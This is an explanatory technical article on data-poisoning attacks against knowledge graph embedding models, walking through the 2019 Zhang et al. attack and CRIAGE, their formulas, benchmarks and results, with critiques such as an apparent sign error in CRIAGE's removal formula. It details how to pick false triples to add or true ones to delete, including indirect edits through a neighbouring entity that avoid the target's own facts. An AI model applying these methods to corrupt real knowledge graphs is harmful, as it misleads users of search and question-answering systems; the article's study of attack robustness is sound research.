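# Adversarial additions and deletions in knowledge graphs: CRIAGE, data poisoning and related attacks on link prediction

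## How can editing a knowledge graph change what a model predicts?

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Athens, located in, Greece). The subjects and objects are the graph's entities. Well-known graphs include Freebase, a general collection of facts, and WordNet, a database of how words relate to one another. Search engines, recommender systems and question-answering programs use such graphs, but the large ones are missing many facts. In Freebase and DBpedia, more than 66 per cent of the entries for people lack a birthplace, according to figures cited in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017).

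Link prediction fills those gaps. A program receives a triple with one entity missing, such as (John, has nationality, ?), and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. The program usually uses an embedding model, which represents each entity and relation as a vector, a list of perhaps 200 numbers, and computes a triple's score from the vectors of its two entities and its relation.

Since 2019, researchers have studied how to mislead these models by editing the graph. An attacker adds a false triple or removes a true one, and after retraining, the model gives a lower rank to a fact it used to rank first. In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) presented CRIAGE, which they believed to be the first such attack on link prediction. Besides studying security, they wanted to explain predictions,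 since a prediction that changes when one fact is removed probably depended on that fact.

### From triples to scores

Embedding models differ mainly in their scoring function, the formula that turns three vectors into one number. Write s, r and o for the vectors of subject, relation and object. In TransE, a relation is a displacement that should carry the subject to the object:

score = −‖s + r − o‖

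The bars denote a distance, so the best possible score is 0. With s = (1, 2) and r = (2, −1), an object at (3, 1) scores 0 and an object at (3, 3) scores −2.

DistMult multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

score = Σₖ sₖ rₖ oₖ

The order of the factors doesn't matter, so (cat, is a kind of, feline) and (feline, is a kind of, cat) receive the same score. DistMult can therefore model only symmetric relations, as *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2017) points out, and *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this assumption "clearly unrealistic". DistMult still predicts well, and it beat every baseline on Freebase data in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014). The paper attributes this result to the model's simple form, because Freebase has many relations with few training examples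 each.

ComplEx repairs the symmetry by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part:

score = Re(Σₖ sₖ rₖ ōₖ)

Re takes the real part of the sum, and the bar over o reverses the sign of its imaginary part, so the order of subject and object can affect the score. Swapping them leaves the score unchanged if the relation vector is purely real and reverses its sign if the vector is purely imaginary. Most relation vectors end up with both real and imaginary parts. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, compared the models on each relation in WordNet data, using a scale where 1 means that the right entity always comes first. For "hypernym", which links a word to a broader one, ComplEx scored 0.953, DistMult 0.791 and TransE 0.446. For "similar to", which is symmetric, ComplEx and DistMult both scored 1.000 and TransE only 0.244.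 TransE does poorly there because the same displacement must lead from s to o and back again, so it has to be close to zero, which makes s and o nearly coincide.

ConvE passes the subject and relation vectors through a small neural network before the final multiplication. It reshapes each vector into a grid, stacks the two grids, and slides small filters over the result, as an image-recognition network does over pixels. It then flattens the output, projects it to the length of an entity vector, and takes the dot product with o (the sum of the products of matching coordinates).

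TransE is an additive model because it computes scores by adding vectors and measuring a distance, while DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE are multiplicative. An attack that exploits the algebra of one family may fail on the other. Pezeshkpour and colleagues built CRIAGE for scores of the form z · o, where z depends only on subject and relation. This form covers DistMult and ConvE, and they put a derivation for TransE in an appendix. By contrast, a deletion attack that Zhang and colleagues published in the same year worked well on TransE in later tests, but much less well on DistMult and ComplEx.

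### Why one triple can move another triple's score

A knowledge graph contains only facts that somebody took to be true, so a model trained on those alone could give every triple a high score. Training programs therefore create false examples, called synthetic negatives, by replacing the subject or object of a real triple with another entity. A few of these will be true facts missing from the graph, but training still treats them as false.

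The model then adjusts its vectors until real triples score above the manufactured ones. For TransE, *Leveraging Lexical Resources for Learning Entity Embeddings in Multi-Relational Data* (2016) gives the quantity to minimise as a sum, over pairs of a real triple and a corrupted one, of

max(0, γ + d(s + r, o) − d(s′ + r, o′))

Here d is the distance, and the primes mark the corrupted triple, in which either s or o has changed. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the corrupted triple's distance exceeds the real one's by at least the margin γ. ConvE, like CRIAGE's version of DistMult, instead uses a cross-entropy loss, which pushes the estimated probability of an observed triple towards 1 and that of an unobserved one towards 0.

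Each entity has one vector, which is used to score every triple that contains it, so training on a new triple about Violante of Bavaria changes the scores of the old triples about her. A simplified calculation for TransE, with squared distances and no negative examples, shows roughly how large the effect is. If n triples point to an entity, its best position is the average of the n places they point to. Adding a false triple that points to a spot at distance D from that average moves the entity by D/(n + 1), which is a third of the way if n is 2 and a twentieth if n is 19. In real training, the other vectors also move and the negative examples resist the shift. But the calculation suggests that entities with few triples are the easiest to move, and the experiments confirm this.

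### Measuring the damage

To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples, hide one entity in each and check how highly the model ranks it. A query may have several correct answers, so to avoid penalising a model for ranking another one higher, the standard procedure removes every other candidate that forms a known triple in the training, validation or test data. The correct entity's rank is 1 plus the number of remaining candidates with a higher score.

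Suppose the hidden fact is (Mira, speaks, Italian), and the training graph already contains (Mira, speaks, French). An attacker adds one false triple about Italian, and the model is retrained. The scores below are invented, and all other entities score under 5.

| Candidate | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| French (known, so filtered out) | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Italian (correct) | 7.4 | 5.2 |
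| Spanish | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Greek | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Dutch | 5.9 | 6.0 |

With French out of the list, Italian falls from rank 1 to rank 4. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all queries, so for this single query it drops from 1 to 0.25. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct entity ranks among the first k. Here Hits@1 and Hits@3 both drop from 1 to 0, while Hits@10 stays at 1 and does not reflect the attack. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. The fall from rank 1 to 4 lowers it by 0.75, and a further fall from 4 to 40 would lower it by only 0.225. Averaging over many queries can also hide an attack on one of them. If Mira's query were one of 100 and the other 99 stayed at rank 1, MRR would be 0.9925, which is why most studies of targeted attacks report the metrics over the targets alone.

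An attacker who wants Spanish to overtake Italian gains nothing by adding (Mira, speaks, Spanish) to the graph, because the filter would then treat that triple as known and remove it from the ranking. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, call such a false competitor a decoy triple, and their attacker has to raise its score indirectly, through other triples.

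Tied scores are a smaller problem. The rule above counts only strictly higher scores, so a tie favours the correct entity, and a model that gives many entities the same score would look better than it is. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) tested placing the correct triple first, last or at random among triples with the same score. ConvE's MRR on a WordNet benchmark was 0.444 each time, so the placement made no difference, at least for that model.

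### What the attacker may know and do

All of these attacks are data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data and the effect appears after the model is retrained. An evasion attack instead alters the input when the model is used, as when faint changes to a photograph fool an image classifier. Evasion is difficult against embedding models because a query such as (Mira, speaks, ?) consists of two names from fixed lists, and nobody can change a name slightly. The graph is easier to alter, since many large graphs grow automatically from users' contributions or from the web.

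Attacks usually assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and can read its learned vectors, but can influence them only through the training triples. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) adopts this setting from the 2019 attacks. The budget, the number of edits allowed, is usually one addition or deletion for each target triple. For attacks on overall ranking quality, which have no chosen target, the budget is a share of the training graph.

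The edit must also fall within the target's neighbourhood, which papers define differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues include all triples that share an entity with the target, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues include only triples that have the same object as the target. The narrower definition can exclude the best evidence. If the target is (feline, hyponym, cat), the mirrored fact (cat, hypernym, feline) is nearly conclusive evidence for it, but that fact has "cat" as its subject, so the narrower definition rules out deleting it. Results based on different neighbourhoods are not directly comparable, so Bhardwaj and colleagues reran the older attacks under their own definition.

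In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on the original graph, pick target triples that it ranks highly, choose and apply the edits, train a new model with the same settings, and compare the targets' ranks in the two models. One retraining covers all the targets, so allowing one edit per target can mean making a hundred or several thousand edits to the graph at once.

The choice of targets has a large effect on the results. In their instance-attribution experiments, Bhardwaj and colleagues drew 100 targets from the test triples at rank 1, so MRR starts at 1.00 and can only fall. On a Freebase benchmark, adding random triples anywhere in the graph lowered ComplEx's MRR from 1.00 to 0.66. A hundred random triples added to 272,115 can hardly cause that drop by themselves. More likely, many of the targets had ranked first by a small margin, and any retraining changes the order of triples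 with such close scores. In their work on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues accepted targets down to rank 10, and random additions lowered ComplEx's MRR on the same benchmark only from 0.61 to 0.55, although the edits ran into the thousands. In any of these studies, the gap between an attack and random edits is therefore a much better measure of the attack's effect than the fall from the starting value.

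### The benchmark graphs

Early work on embedding models relied on WN18, a subset of WordNet, and FB15k, a subset of Freebase. Both were too easy because they contain many pairs of inverse relations. When researchers split the triples at random, a triple often landed in the test set while its inverse was in the training set. A model could then predict the answer just by learning that "hyponym" reverses "hypernym". Toutanova and Chen reported the problem in 2015 and put the leakage at 94 per cent for WN18 and 81 per cent for FB15k.

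Dettmers and colleagues measured how much this mattered with a program that only looked for pairs of relations that almost always reverse each other, then answered each test query by looking up the mirrored triple. Its MRR was 0.963 on WN18, against 0.943 for ConvE, and 0.660 on FB15k, against 0.657. Toutanova and Chen had already derived FB15k-237 from FB15k by removing the inverse relations, and there the program's MRR fell to 0.010. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 in the same way, but the program still scored 0.35 on it. The procedure leaves symmetric relations such as "similar to" in place, and for these the mirrored triple uses the same relation. A model trained on WN18RR can therefore still rely on single mirrored facts, which may help explain why an attack does well there.

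The table gives the graph sizes reported in the attack papers and by Trouillon and colleagues. YAGO3-10 consists mostly of facts about people, such as citizenship, gender and profession.

| Benchmark | Entities | Relations | Training triples | Triples per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 141,442 | 3.5 |
| WN18RR | 40,559 | 11 | 86,835 | 2.1 |
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 483,142 | 32.3 |
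| FB15k-237 | 14,505 | 237 | 272,115 | 18.8 |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,170 | 37 | 1,079,040 | 8.8 |

The ratio in the last column differs clearly between the benchmarks. One edit changes a much larger share of the facts available to a model about a typical WordNet entity than about a typical Freebase one. Bhardwaj and colleagues give this as the likely reason their deletions were far more damaging on WN18RR than on FB15k-237.

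### Two obstacles for every method

The influence of a training triple on a target is the change in the target's score when the model is retrained without that triple. An attacker with unlimited computing time could find the most damaging edit by trying every possible one and retraining the model each time. Pezeshkpour and colleagues retrained for each candidate on two toy graphs, Nations with 14 entities and Kinship with 104, to check their estimates against the true changes in score. On anything larger this takes too long, since the time for one retraining grows at least in proportion to the size of the graph.

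The other obstacle is the number of candidates, especially for additions. If an added triple must have the same object as the target but can have any subject and relation, YAGO3-10 allows 123,170 × 37 candidates, or more than 4.5 million, for a single target. Dettmers and colleagues needed 45 seconds for one training pass of ConvE over the smaller FB15k. At that speed, one pass per candidate would take about six and a half years, and proper training takes many passes. If the attacker can add two triples, there are about ten trillion possible pairs.

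Attacks on simpler graphs, which have only one kind of link, avoid the search by computing a gradient for every possible link at once to see which way each would shift the prediction. A knowledge graph has too many possible links for that. FB15k-237 has about 50 billion, since any of its 14,505 entities can be the subject or the object of any of its 237 relations.

Deletions are much easier to search than additions because an attacker can delete only existing triples. Even in FB15k-237, a target has at most some thousands of neighbours, compared with millions of possible additions. With a fast estimate of influence, an attacker can score every neighbour and remove the one with the highest estimated influence. Scoring every possible addition is slow even with a fast formula, because it has to run millions of times for each target, so the attacker also needs a way to find good candidates without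 checking most of them.

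## How does the 2019 data poisoning attack choose facts to add or delete?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, avoided both obstacles by estimating the effect of each edit without retraining and by considering only a random sample of the possible additions. Their attacker starts from the trained model and computes the direction in which moving one entity's vector would reduce the target triple's plausibility fastest. A short formula then gives each candidate edit a benefit score, which estimates how far the edit would push the vector in that direction. The attacker makes the M highest-scoring edits, where M is the budget.

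The attack targets a triple that is absent from the training data, such as a test triple. Moving the vector in the opposite direction would promote a false triple, but Zhang and colleagues developed and tested only the attack that demotes a true one.

### Why the attack moves entities and not relations

An attacker could try to change a triple's score by shifting the vectors of its two entities or its relation. Zhang and colleagues did not target the relation's vector because a relation usually appears in far more triples than an entity does, so a few edits barely change it. They compared Freebase's 30 million entities with its 1,345 relation types, but the second figure is for FB15k. Akrami, Saeef and colleagues counted 31,771 relations in a May 2013 Freebase snapshot (*Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, 2020).

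The argument still holds, because a relation in that snapshot has about 11,800 triples on average. In FB15k's training data, the average relation has 359 triples, while the average entity appears in about 65, as subject or object. In WN18, the corresponding averages are 7,858 and 7. But some relations are far below average. Akrami and colleagues found 3,568 relations in the snapshot with only one triple each, and for a target with such a relation, moving the relation's vector might be the easier attack.

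### From a direction to a ranked list of edits

For a target (s, r, o), the attacker computes the gradient of the score f with respect to the subject's vector. The gradient points in the direction in which a small move of s would raise the score fastest, so the attacker wants the opposite:

shift = −ε · ∂f/∂s

The step size ε scales the length of the move. An attacker could treat the object in the same way, but the paper's formulas deal with the subject, and Bhardwaj and colleagues report that its experiments did too.

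In a two-dimensional example, suppose TransE uses a squared distance, so that f = −‖s + r − o‖², and the target has s = (0, 0), r = (1, 0) and o = (1, 1). The sum s + r is (1, 0), which is a distance of 1 from o, so the target scores −1. The gradient with respect to s is −2(s + r − o) = (0, 2), and a step of 0.25 against it gives the desired shift, (0, −0.5). If s were (0, −0.5), the distance would increase to 1.5 and the target's score would fall to −2.25.

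The attacker can't move the vector by hand and has to find triples that make the training program move it. For an added triple with the same subject, a relation r′ and an object o′, the score is

benefit of adding = λ₂ f(s + shift, r′, o′) − λ₃ f(s, r′, o′)

The attacker sets the constant weights λ₂ and λ₃. The benefit is high when the new triple fits badly now but would fit well with the subject in its shifted position, because training can then improve the fit by moving the subject toward that position.

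Suppose the attacker is considering a relation with the vector (0, 1) and all weights are 1. The candidates below differ only in their object.

| Object of the added triple | Score with s at (0, 0) | Score with s at (0, −0.5) | Benefit of adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The attacker adds the triple with the object (0, 0.5), because the other triple already fits perfectly and would help hold the subject in place.

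Deletions use the same two quantities the other way round:

benefit of deleting = f(s, r′, o′) − λ₁ f(s + shift, r′, o′)

With a weight of 1, the deletion score is the addition score with its sign reversed. If the graph already contained the triple with the object (0, 1), deleting it would score +0.25, because it keeps the subject at (0, 0). Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a highly plausible triple has contributed a lot to the subject's vector, so deleting it should matter. But if the triple would stay plausible after the shift, it helps the attacker and should remain. Researchers later reused the deletion score to explain predictions. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) treats the triples with the highest scores as the ones a prediction depended on.

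The formula doesn't quite match that reasoning, at least for squared TransE with equal weights. Write p = o′ − r′ for the position at which a candidate triple would fit the subject perfectly. The algebra then reduces to

benefit of adding = 2 (p − s) · shift − ‖shift‖²

so the benefit keeps growing as p moves further along the wanted direction. A triple that would place the subject at (0, −3) scores 2.75, far more than the one in the table that fits the shifted position exactly. Among deletions, the highest scores go to triples that would place the subject far away on the opposite side, and those triples fit badly at present. The current plausibility of the triple, which was supposed to measure its contribution, has cancelled out. This isn't necessarily a fault. In the averaging calculation for TransE given earlier, a triple that points far from the average also moves the average most. Unequal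 weights would bring plausibility back into the score, but Zhang and colleagues give no values for the weights or the step size.

A more serious weakness is that the score treats every other vector as fixed. Training on an added triple can improve the fit by moving the object's vector while barely changing the subject's. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with the change in a target's score after retraining, so the only evidence that the score works is the fall in the targets' ranks.

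### Sampling the possible additions

The attacker can score every possible deletion, but each target has about 737,000 possible additions in WN18 and 20 million in FB15k, so Zhang and colleagues scored only a random subset of the additions. On a laptop with 4 GB of memory, choosing additions for one target took 3.36 seconds on average, and choosing deletions took 0.13 seconds.

They didn't report the size of the subset or, as far as Bhardwaj and colleagues could find, publish their code. When Bhardwaj and colleagues rebuilt the attack, they tried arbitrarily chosen sample sizes of 5 per cent and 20 per cent. The targets' MRR after the attack differed by at most 0.02 between the two, except for TransE on WN18RR, where it fell to 0.81 with the larger sample and 0.86 with the smaller one. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that the sampling made the additions weak. But a 5 per cent sample still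 contains tens of thousands of candidates, and quadrupling it barely helped, so the benefit score seems the more likely cause.

### Attacking through a neighbour

All the edits so far involve the target's own subject, where anyone checking the target would look first. Zhang and colleagues also designed an indirect attack, which edits triples about a different entity, called a proxy, some steps away from the subject. Suppose the target is (Mira, speaks, Italian) and the graph contains (Mira, lives in, Lugano). The attacker changes triples about Lugano, so retraining moves Lugano's vector, which in turn moves Mira's vector because the "lives in" triple connects them.

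The attacker works backwards from the shift wanted for Mira. For the next entity on the path, the attacker looks for a move of fixed length that maximises how much better the linking triple fits Mira's shifted position than her present one. With squared TransE, the neighbour should move in the same direction as the subject, which in the two-dimensional example means a move of (0, −0.25). The attacker repeats this calculation along the path to the proxy, then scores edits to the proxy's triples with the same benefit formulas as before.

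An effect that travels through several entities can fade on the way, especially at entities with many triples, which are hard to move. The attack therefore subtracts a penalty for well-connected intermediates:

benefit of an indirect edit = benefit at the proxy − λ log(m + M)

Here m is roughly the average number of triples attached to the entities along the path, and M is the largest such number. The maximum has its own term because a single hub can block a path whose other entities are easy to move. The logarithm is about 2 for a path through entities with 3 and 5 triples, and about 6 for a path through entities with 3 and 400.

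The experiments didn't really test this penalty. Zhang and colleagues fixed the path length at one step, so the proxy was always a direct neighbour of the subject. With no entity between them, the sum in the printed formula has no terms. Even if the sum included the subject's own triples, their number would be the same for every path from that subject, so the penalty wouldn't affect which proxy is chosen.

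### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 test triples at random from each of FB15k and WN18. They attacked TransE, TransR and RESCAL, each with vectors of length 50. Like TransE, TransR treats a relation as a displacement, but it first projects the entities into a separate space for that relation. RESCAL gives each relation a full matrix W and computes the score as sᵀ W o. DistMult is the special case in which W is nonzero only on its diagonal, so RESCAL belongs to the multiplicative family. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues made the same number of random edits of each kind.

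For each target, the direct attack could add eight triples in FB15k and six in WN18, or delete four in FB15k and one in WN18. It applied the edits for all 100 targets to the graph together. The table gives the targets' mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

| Graph and model | Before | Random additions | Chosen additions | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
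| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The starting values are low partly because the targets were ordinary test triples, many of which the models already ranked badly. The ranks were also probably unfiltered, so other true answers counted as competitors. Zhang and colleagues report an MRR of 0.39 for TransE on WN18. Akrami and colleagues ran the same model and dataset with the same software, OpenKE, and measured 0.395 without the filter and 0.521 with it. For TransR on WN18, Zhang and colleagues report 0.44, which is also close to the unfiltered result of 0.441 and well below the filtered 0.583.

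Adding a decoy triple to the graph helps the attacker only if the filter isn't used. The decoy then becomes a competitor with a high score, and the target can lose a place even if the subject's vector hardly moves. Some of the damage from additions may have come from such decoys, but Zhang and colleagues don't list the triples they added, so the share is unknown.

### Sparse and dense graphs

The attacks did much more harm on WN18 than on FB15k. A single deletion per target cut MRR by 72 to 95 per cent on WN18, depending on the model, while four deletions per target cut it by 25 to 32 per cent on FB15k. On WN18, six additions lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.21, compared with 0.30 for random additions. On FB15k, TransE's MRR was 0.24 after eight chosen additions, the same as after random ones, although the chosen additions lowered Hits@10 slightly more, to 0.42 compared with 0.46.

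Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of triples per entity, and the attack budgets support this explanation. The average WN18 entity is the subject of about 3.5 training triples, so one deletion removes more than a quarter of them and six additions outnumber the originals. The average FB15k entity is the subject of 32, so four deletions remove an eighth. FB15k also has 75 times as many relations as WN18 and fewer mirrored triples, which may also contribute to the difference. But the greater damage to the sparser graph agrees with the averaging calculation and with Bhardwaj and colleagues' later results on WN18RR and FB15k-237.

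### Deletions and additions

Deletion was more effective than addition for every model on both graphs, even with a smaller budget each time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the attacker scored every possible deletion but only a sample of the possible additions. Deletion should also have an advantage because a deleted triple can no longer support the target, whereas an added one has to compete with the triples that remain, and the model can often fit it by moving some other vector. Zhang and colleagues also varied the budget for TransE on WN18, up to eight additions or four deletions per target, and found that the damage grew more slowly as the budget rose. They attribute this to the attack making the best edits first.

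Zhang and colleagues only consider deleting triples that have the same subject as the target. This excludes the target's reverse triple, which has that entity as its object. The exclusion matters for the strong deletion results on WN18, where the training data nearly always contains the reverse triple. If the attack had deleted those triples, a drop like RESCAL's, from 0.41 to 0.02, would be unsurprising.

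The random deletions also do surprisingly little damage. A typical subject has about 3.5 candidates, so a random choice should match the attacker's for a quarter or more of the targets. For RESCAL, those matches alone would lower MRR by about 0.1, yet random deletions lowered it by only 0.01. If the experiments used a wider set of candidates, including triples with the subject in the object position, that would help to explain both oddities. This is hard to settle without the code.

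RESCAL's sharp drop in performance is also hard to reconcile with the later tests, in which the deletion attack did poorly against other multiplicative models. Judging by the 2019 results alone, the attack would seem to work on both families of models.

### The indirect attack and the noise

The indirect attack had much larger budgets. For each target, it could add 60 triples or delete 20 in FB15k, and add 20 or delete 5 in WN18. For 100 targets, the additions in FB15k total 6,000 triples, or 1.2 per cent of its training data. Selecting additions took 14.04 seconds per target, and selecting deletions took 1.22 seconds.

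| Graph and model | Before | Random additions | Chosen additions | Random deletions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

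Most of the drops are between 0.02 and 0.04. The largest is 0.10, for additions against TransR on WN18. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is weaker because only a small part of a proxy's movement reaches the target's subject.

Effects this small are hard to tell from chance. Random edits raised MRR in 11 of the 24 comparisons across the two tables, including all six with random indirect deletions. For TransE on WN18, five random indirect deletions per target raised it by 0.05, more than the 0.04 by which the chosen deletions lowered it. There is no obvious reason for random edits to improve predictions, so these rises roughly indicate how much MRR varies between training runs. With only 100 targets, MRR would change by 0.05 if five of them moved from first place to the bottom of the list, or the reverse. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a different random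 seed barely alters a model's overall MRR but does alter individual predictions, and those changes average out less over 100 targets than over a full test set. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

The effects of direct deletions on WN18 are far too large for this noise to explain. So are those of direct additions there, which lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.19 more than random additions did. On FB15k, direct additions left scores at most 0.03 below those for random additions, which is well within the noise. None of the indirect attack's 12 results is convincing alone, but all are below both the starting value and the result for the matching random edits. The 12 comparisons are not independent because they share targets and starting models, but the consistent pattern still makes a small real effect more likely than none.

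## How does CRIAGE find the one fact that most changes a prediction?

Zhang and colleagues' benefit score doesn't account for how strongly an entity's other triples constrain its vector, and they never compared the score with the effect of retraining. Pezeshkpour and colleagues improved on both points with CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits).

CRIAGE-Remove looks for the existing triple whose removal would lower the target's score most, and CRIAGE-Add looks for the false triple whose addition would lower it most. With the sign reversed, the same procedure finds the addition that would raise the score of a false triple.

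In the paper's running example, the target is (Princess Henriette, has child, Violante of Bavaria). CRIAGE-Remove selected (Ferdinand Maria, has child, Violante of Bavaria), a fact about Henriette's husband. CRIAGE-Add selected (Al Jazira Club, plays for, Violante of Bavaria), which makes no sense as a fact but still changed the prediction.

For both additions and deletions, CRIAGE considers only facts with the same object as the target. Pezeshkpour's dissertation, *Introducing Gradient-Based Methods and Diagnostic Benchmarks to Trace Errors* (2022), explains that these neighbours probably have the most influence and keep the search to a reasonable size. The restriction also simplifies the mathematics, because the estimate only has to track one vector.

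### Estimating the change in score

CRIAGE handles scores of the form z · o. DistMult obtains z by multiplying the subject and relation vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ConvE obtains it from its neural network. Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that an edit moves o and leaves z where it was, so

change in score = z · (new o − old o)

The CRIAGE paper argues that the edited triple directly affects the embedding of the target's object, o, because it contains o, and has only a secondary effect on the embeddings of the target's subject and relation. Estimating that secondary effect would require third derivatives of the loss, and the computation would grow with the cube of the number of parameters.

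Suppose the attacker adds a triple (s′, r′, o), whose subject and relation give the vector z′. How far o moves depends on p, the probability of being true that the model currently assigns to this triple. The cross-entropy loss gains the term −log p, which pulls o in the direction of z′ with strength 1 − p. The pull therefore falls from almost full strength to almost nothing as p rises from near 0 to near 1.

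The object's other triples limit how far the new triple moves o. The Hessian H measures this effect. It is a d × d matrix of second derivatives, where d is the length of the vectors, and it gives the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as o moves. The new triple adds its own curvature, p(1 − p) z′z′ᵀ, where z′z′ᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of coordinates of z′.

Training stops, ideally, where the gradient of the loss is zero. This holds for the old loss at the old o and for the new loss at the retrained o. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the gradient of the new loss as a straight-line function of the object's movement Δo, and setting it to zero at the retrained optimum gives

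0 ≈ −(1 − p) z′ + (H + p(1 − p) z′z′ᵀ) Δo

Solving for the movement and multiplying by the target's z gives the estimate:

change in score ≈ (1 − p) z · (H + p(1 − p) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the object is at (0, 2) and the target's z is (−1, 1), so the target scores 2. The added triple has z′ = (1, 0), so it scores 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Let H = 2I, meaning the other triples resist the object's movement equally in both directions. The new triple exerts a pull of (0.5, 0) and raises the resistance in the first direction to 2.25. The object therefore moves by 0.5/2.25 in that direction, or about (0.222, 0), and the target's score falls by about 0.222, to 1.778. With ten times the resistance, H = 20I, the score would fall by only 0.025.

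The inverse of H exists if the loss curves upward in every direction, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that it does in practice. This is plausible because, with all other vectors fixed, finding the best o is a logistic regression with the z vectors as inputs and o as the weights, and the loss of a logistic regression never curves downward.

### A wrong sign in the removal formula

For removals, Pezeshkpour and colleagues print the same expression with a minus sign in front:

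change in score ≈ −(1 − p) z · (H + p(1 − p) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

The minus sign is right, because removing the triple also removes its pull towards z′. But the plus sign inside the brackets appears to be a mistake. H comes from the loss over the whole graph, so it already includes the curvature of the triple that the attacker wants to remove. The formula should subtract that curvature, but it adds it a second time. If H had left the triple out, H alone would be the right matrix, so the plus sign would still be wrong. Pezeshkpour reprinted the formula unchanged in 2022.

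Work on other models supports subtracting the removed fact's contribution from the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of removing data by taking one step towards the new optimum with the Hessian of the remaining data. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also leaves the data point being assessed out of the Hessian.

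In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the triple with z′ = (1, 0) is already in the graph and H is still 2I. Removing it lowers the resistance in the first direction to 1.75, so the object moves by −0.5/1.75, or −0.286. The printed formula gives −0.222, which is 22 per cent too small. In general, the printed estimate equals the corrected one multiplied by (1 − h)/(1 + h), where

h = p(1 − p) z′ᵀ H⁻¹ z′

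This number, the triple's leverage, is the share of the resistance in the triple's own direction that the triple itself supplies, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.125 in the example. At a leverage of 0.5, the printed estimate is a third of the corrected one.

The mistake never changes the sign of an estimate, but it can change which triple ranks first, because it most shrinks the estimates for high-leverage triples, the ones that the object's position depends on. These should be more common for entities with few triples. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that even ordinary influence functions, which neither add nor subtract the curvature, tend to underestimate the effect of removals when a model has many parameters for its data. The printed CRIAGE formula underestimates it further.

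The loss function also makes the formula less reliable for some edits. For each subject and relation in the training data, it treats every entity as a possible object, with the label 1 if the triple is in the graph and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the graph lists two children of Ferdinand Maria and the attacker deletes the triple about Violante. Because the other child's triple remains, training still includes every entity as a possible child of his, and Violante becomes a negative example. Her triple's curvature term stays in H, but the gradient changes by the whole of z′ instead of (1 − p) z′. If the model had given the triple a probability of 0.95, the change is twenty times what the formula assumes. Additions have the same problem when the graph already contains a triple with the chosen subject and relation. The formula is therefore most reliable for edits that create or remove a subject–relation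 pair entirely.

### Searching for a false triple to add

For removals, CRIAGE can apply the formula to every triple that shares the target's object, but for additions there are more than 4.5 million candidates per target in YAGO3-10. The formula depends on the added subject and relation only through z′, a list of numbers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore let z′ vary freely, follow the gradient of the estimated damage to a good value, and then look for a real subject and relation that produce it.

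The formula has no maximum, which is a problem for the free search that the paper doesn't discuss. In the two-dimensional example, a vector that points directly away from the target's z, such as (1, −1), gives an estimated change of −0.80. Doubling its length gives −1.83, and doubling it again gives −3.98. As z′ grows in this direction, the added triple's predicted probability keeps falling, so the triple pulls at full strength and adds almost no curvature, and the estimated damage grows in proportion to the length of z′. The vectors of real subject–relation pairs have limited lengths, so the search can easily end far from all of them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tuned the step size of the search but mention no limit on the length of z′, so the result presumably depends on when the search stops.

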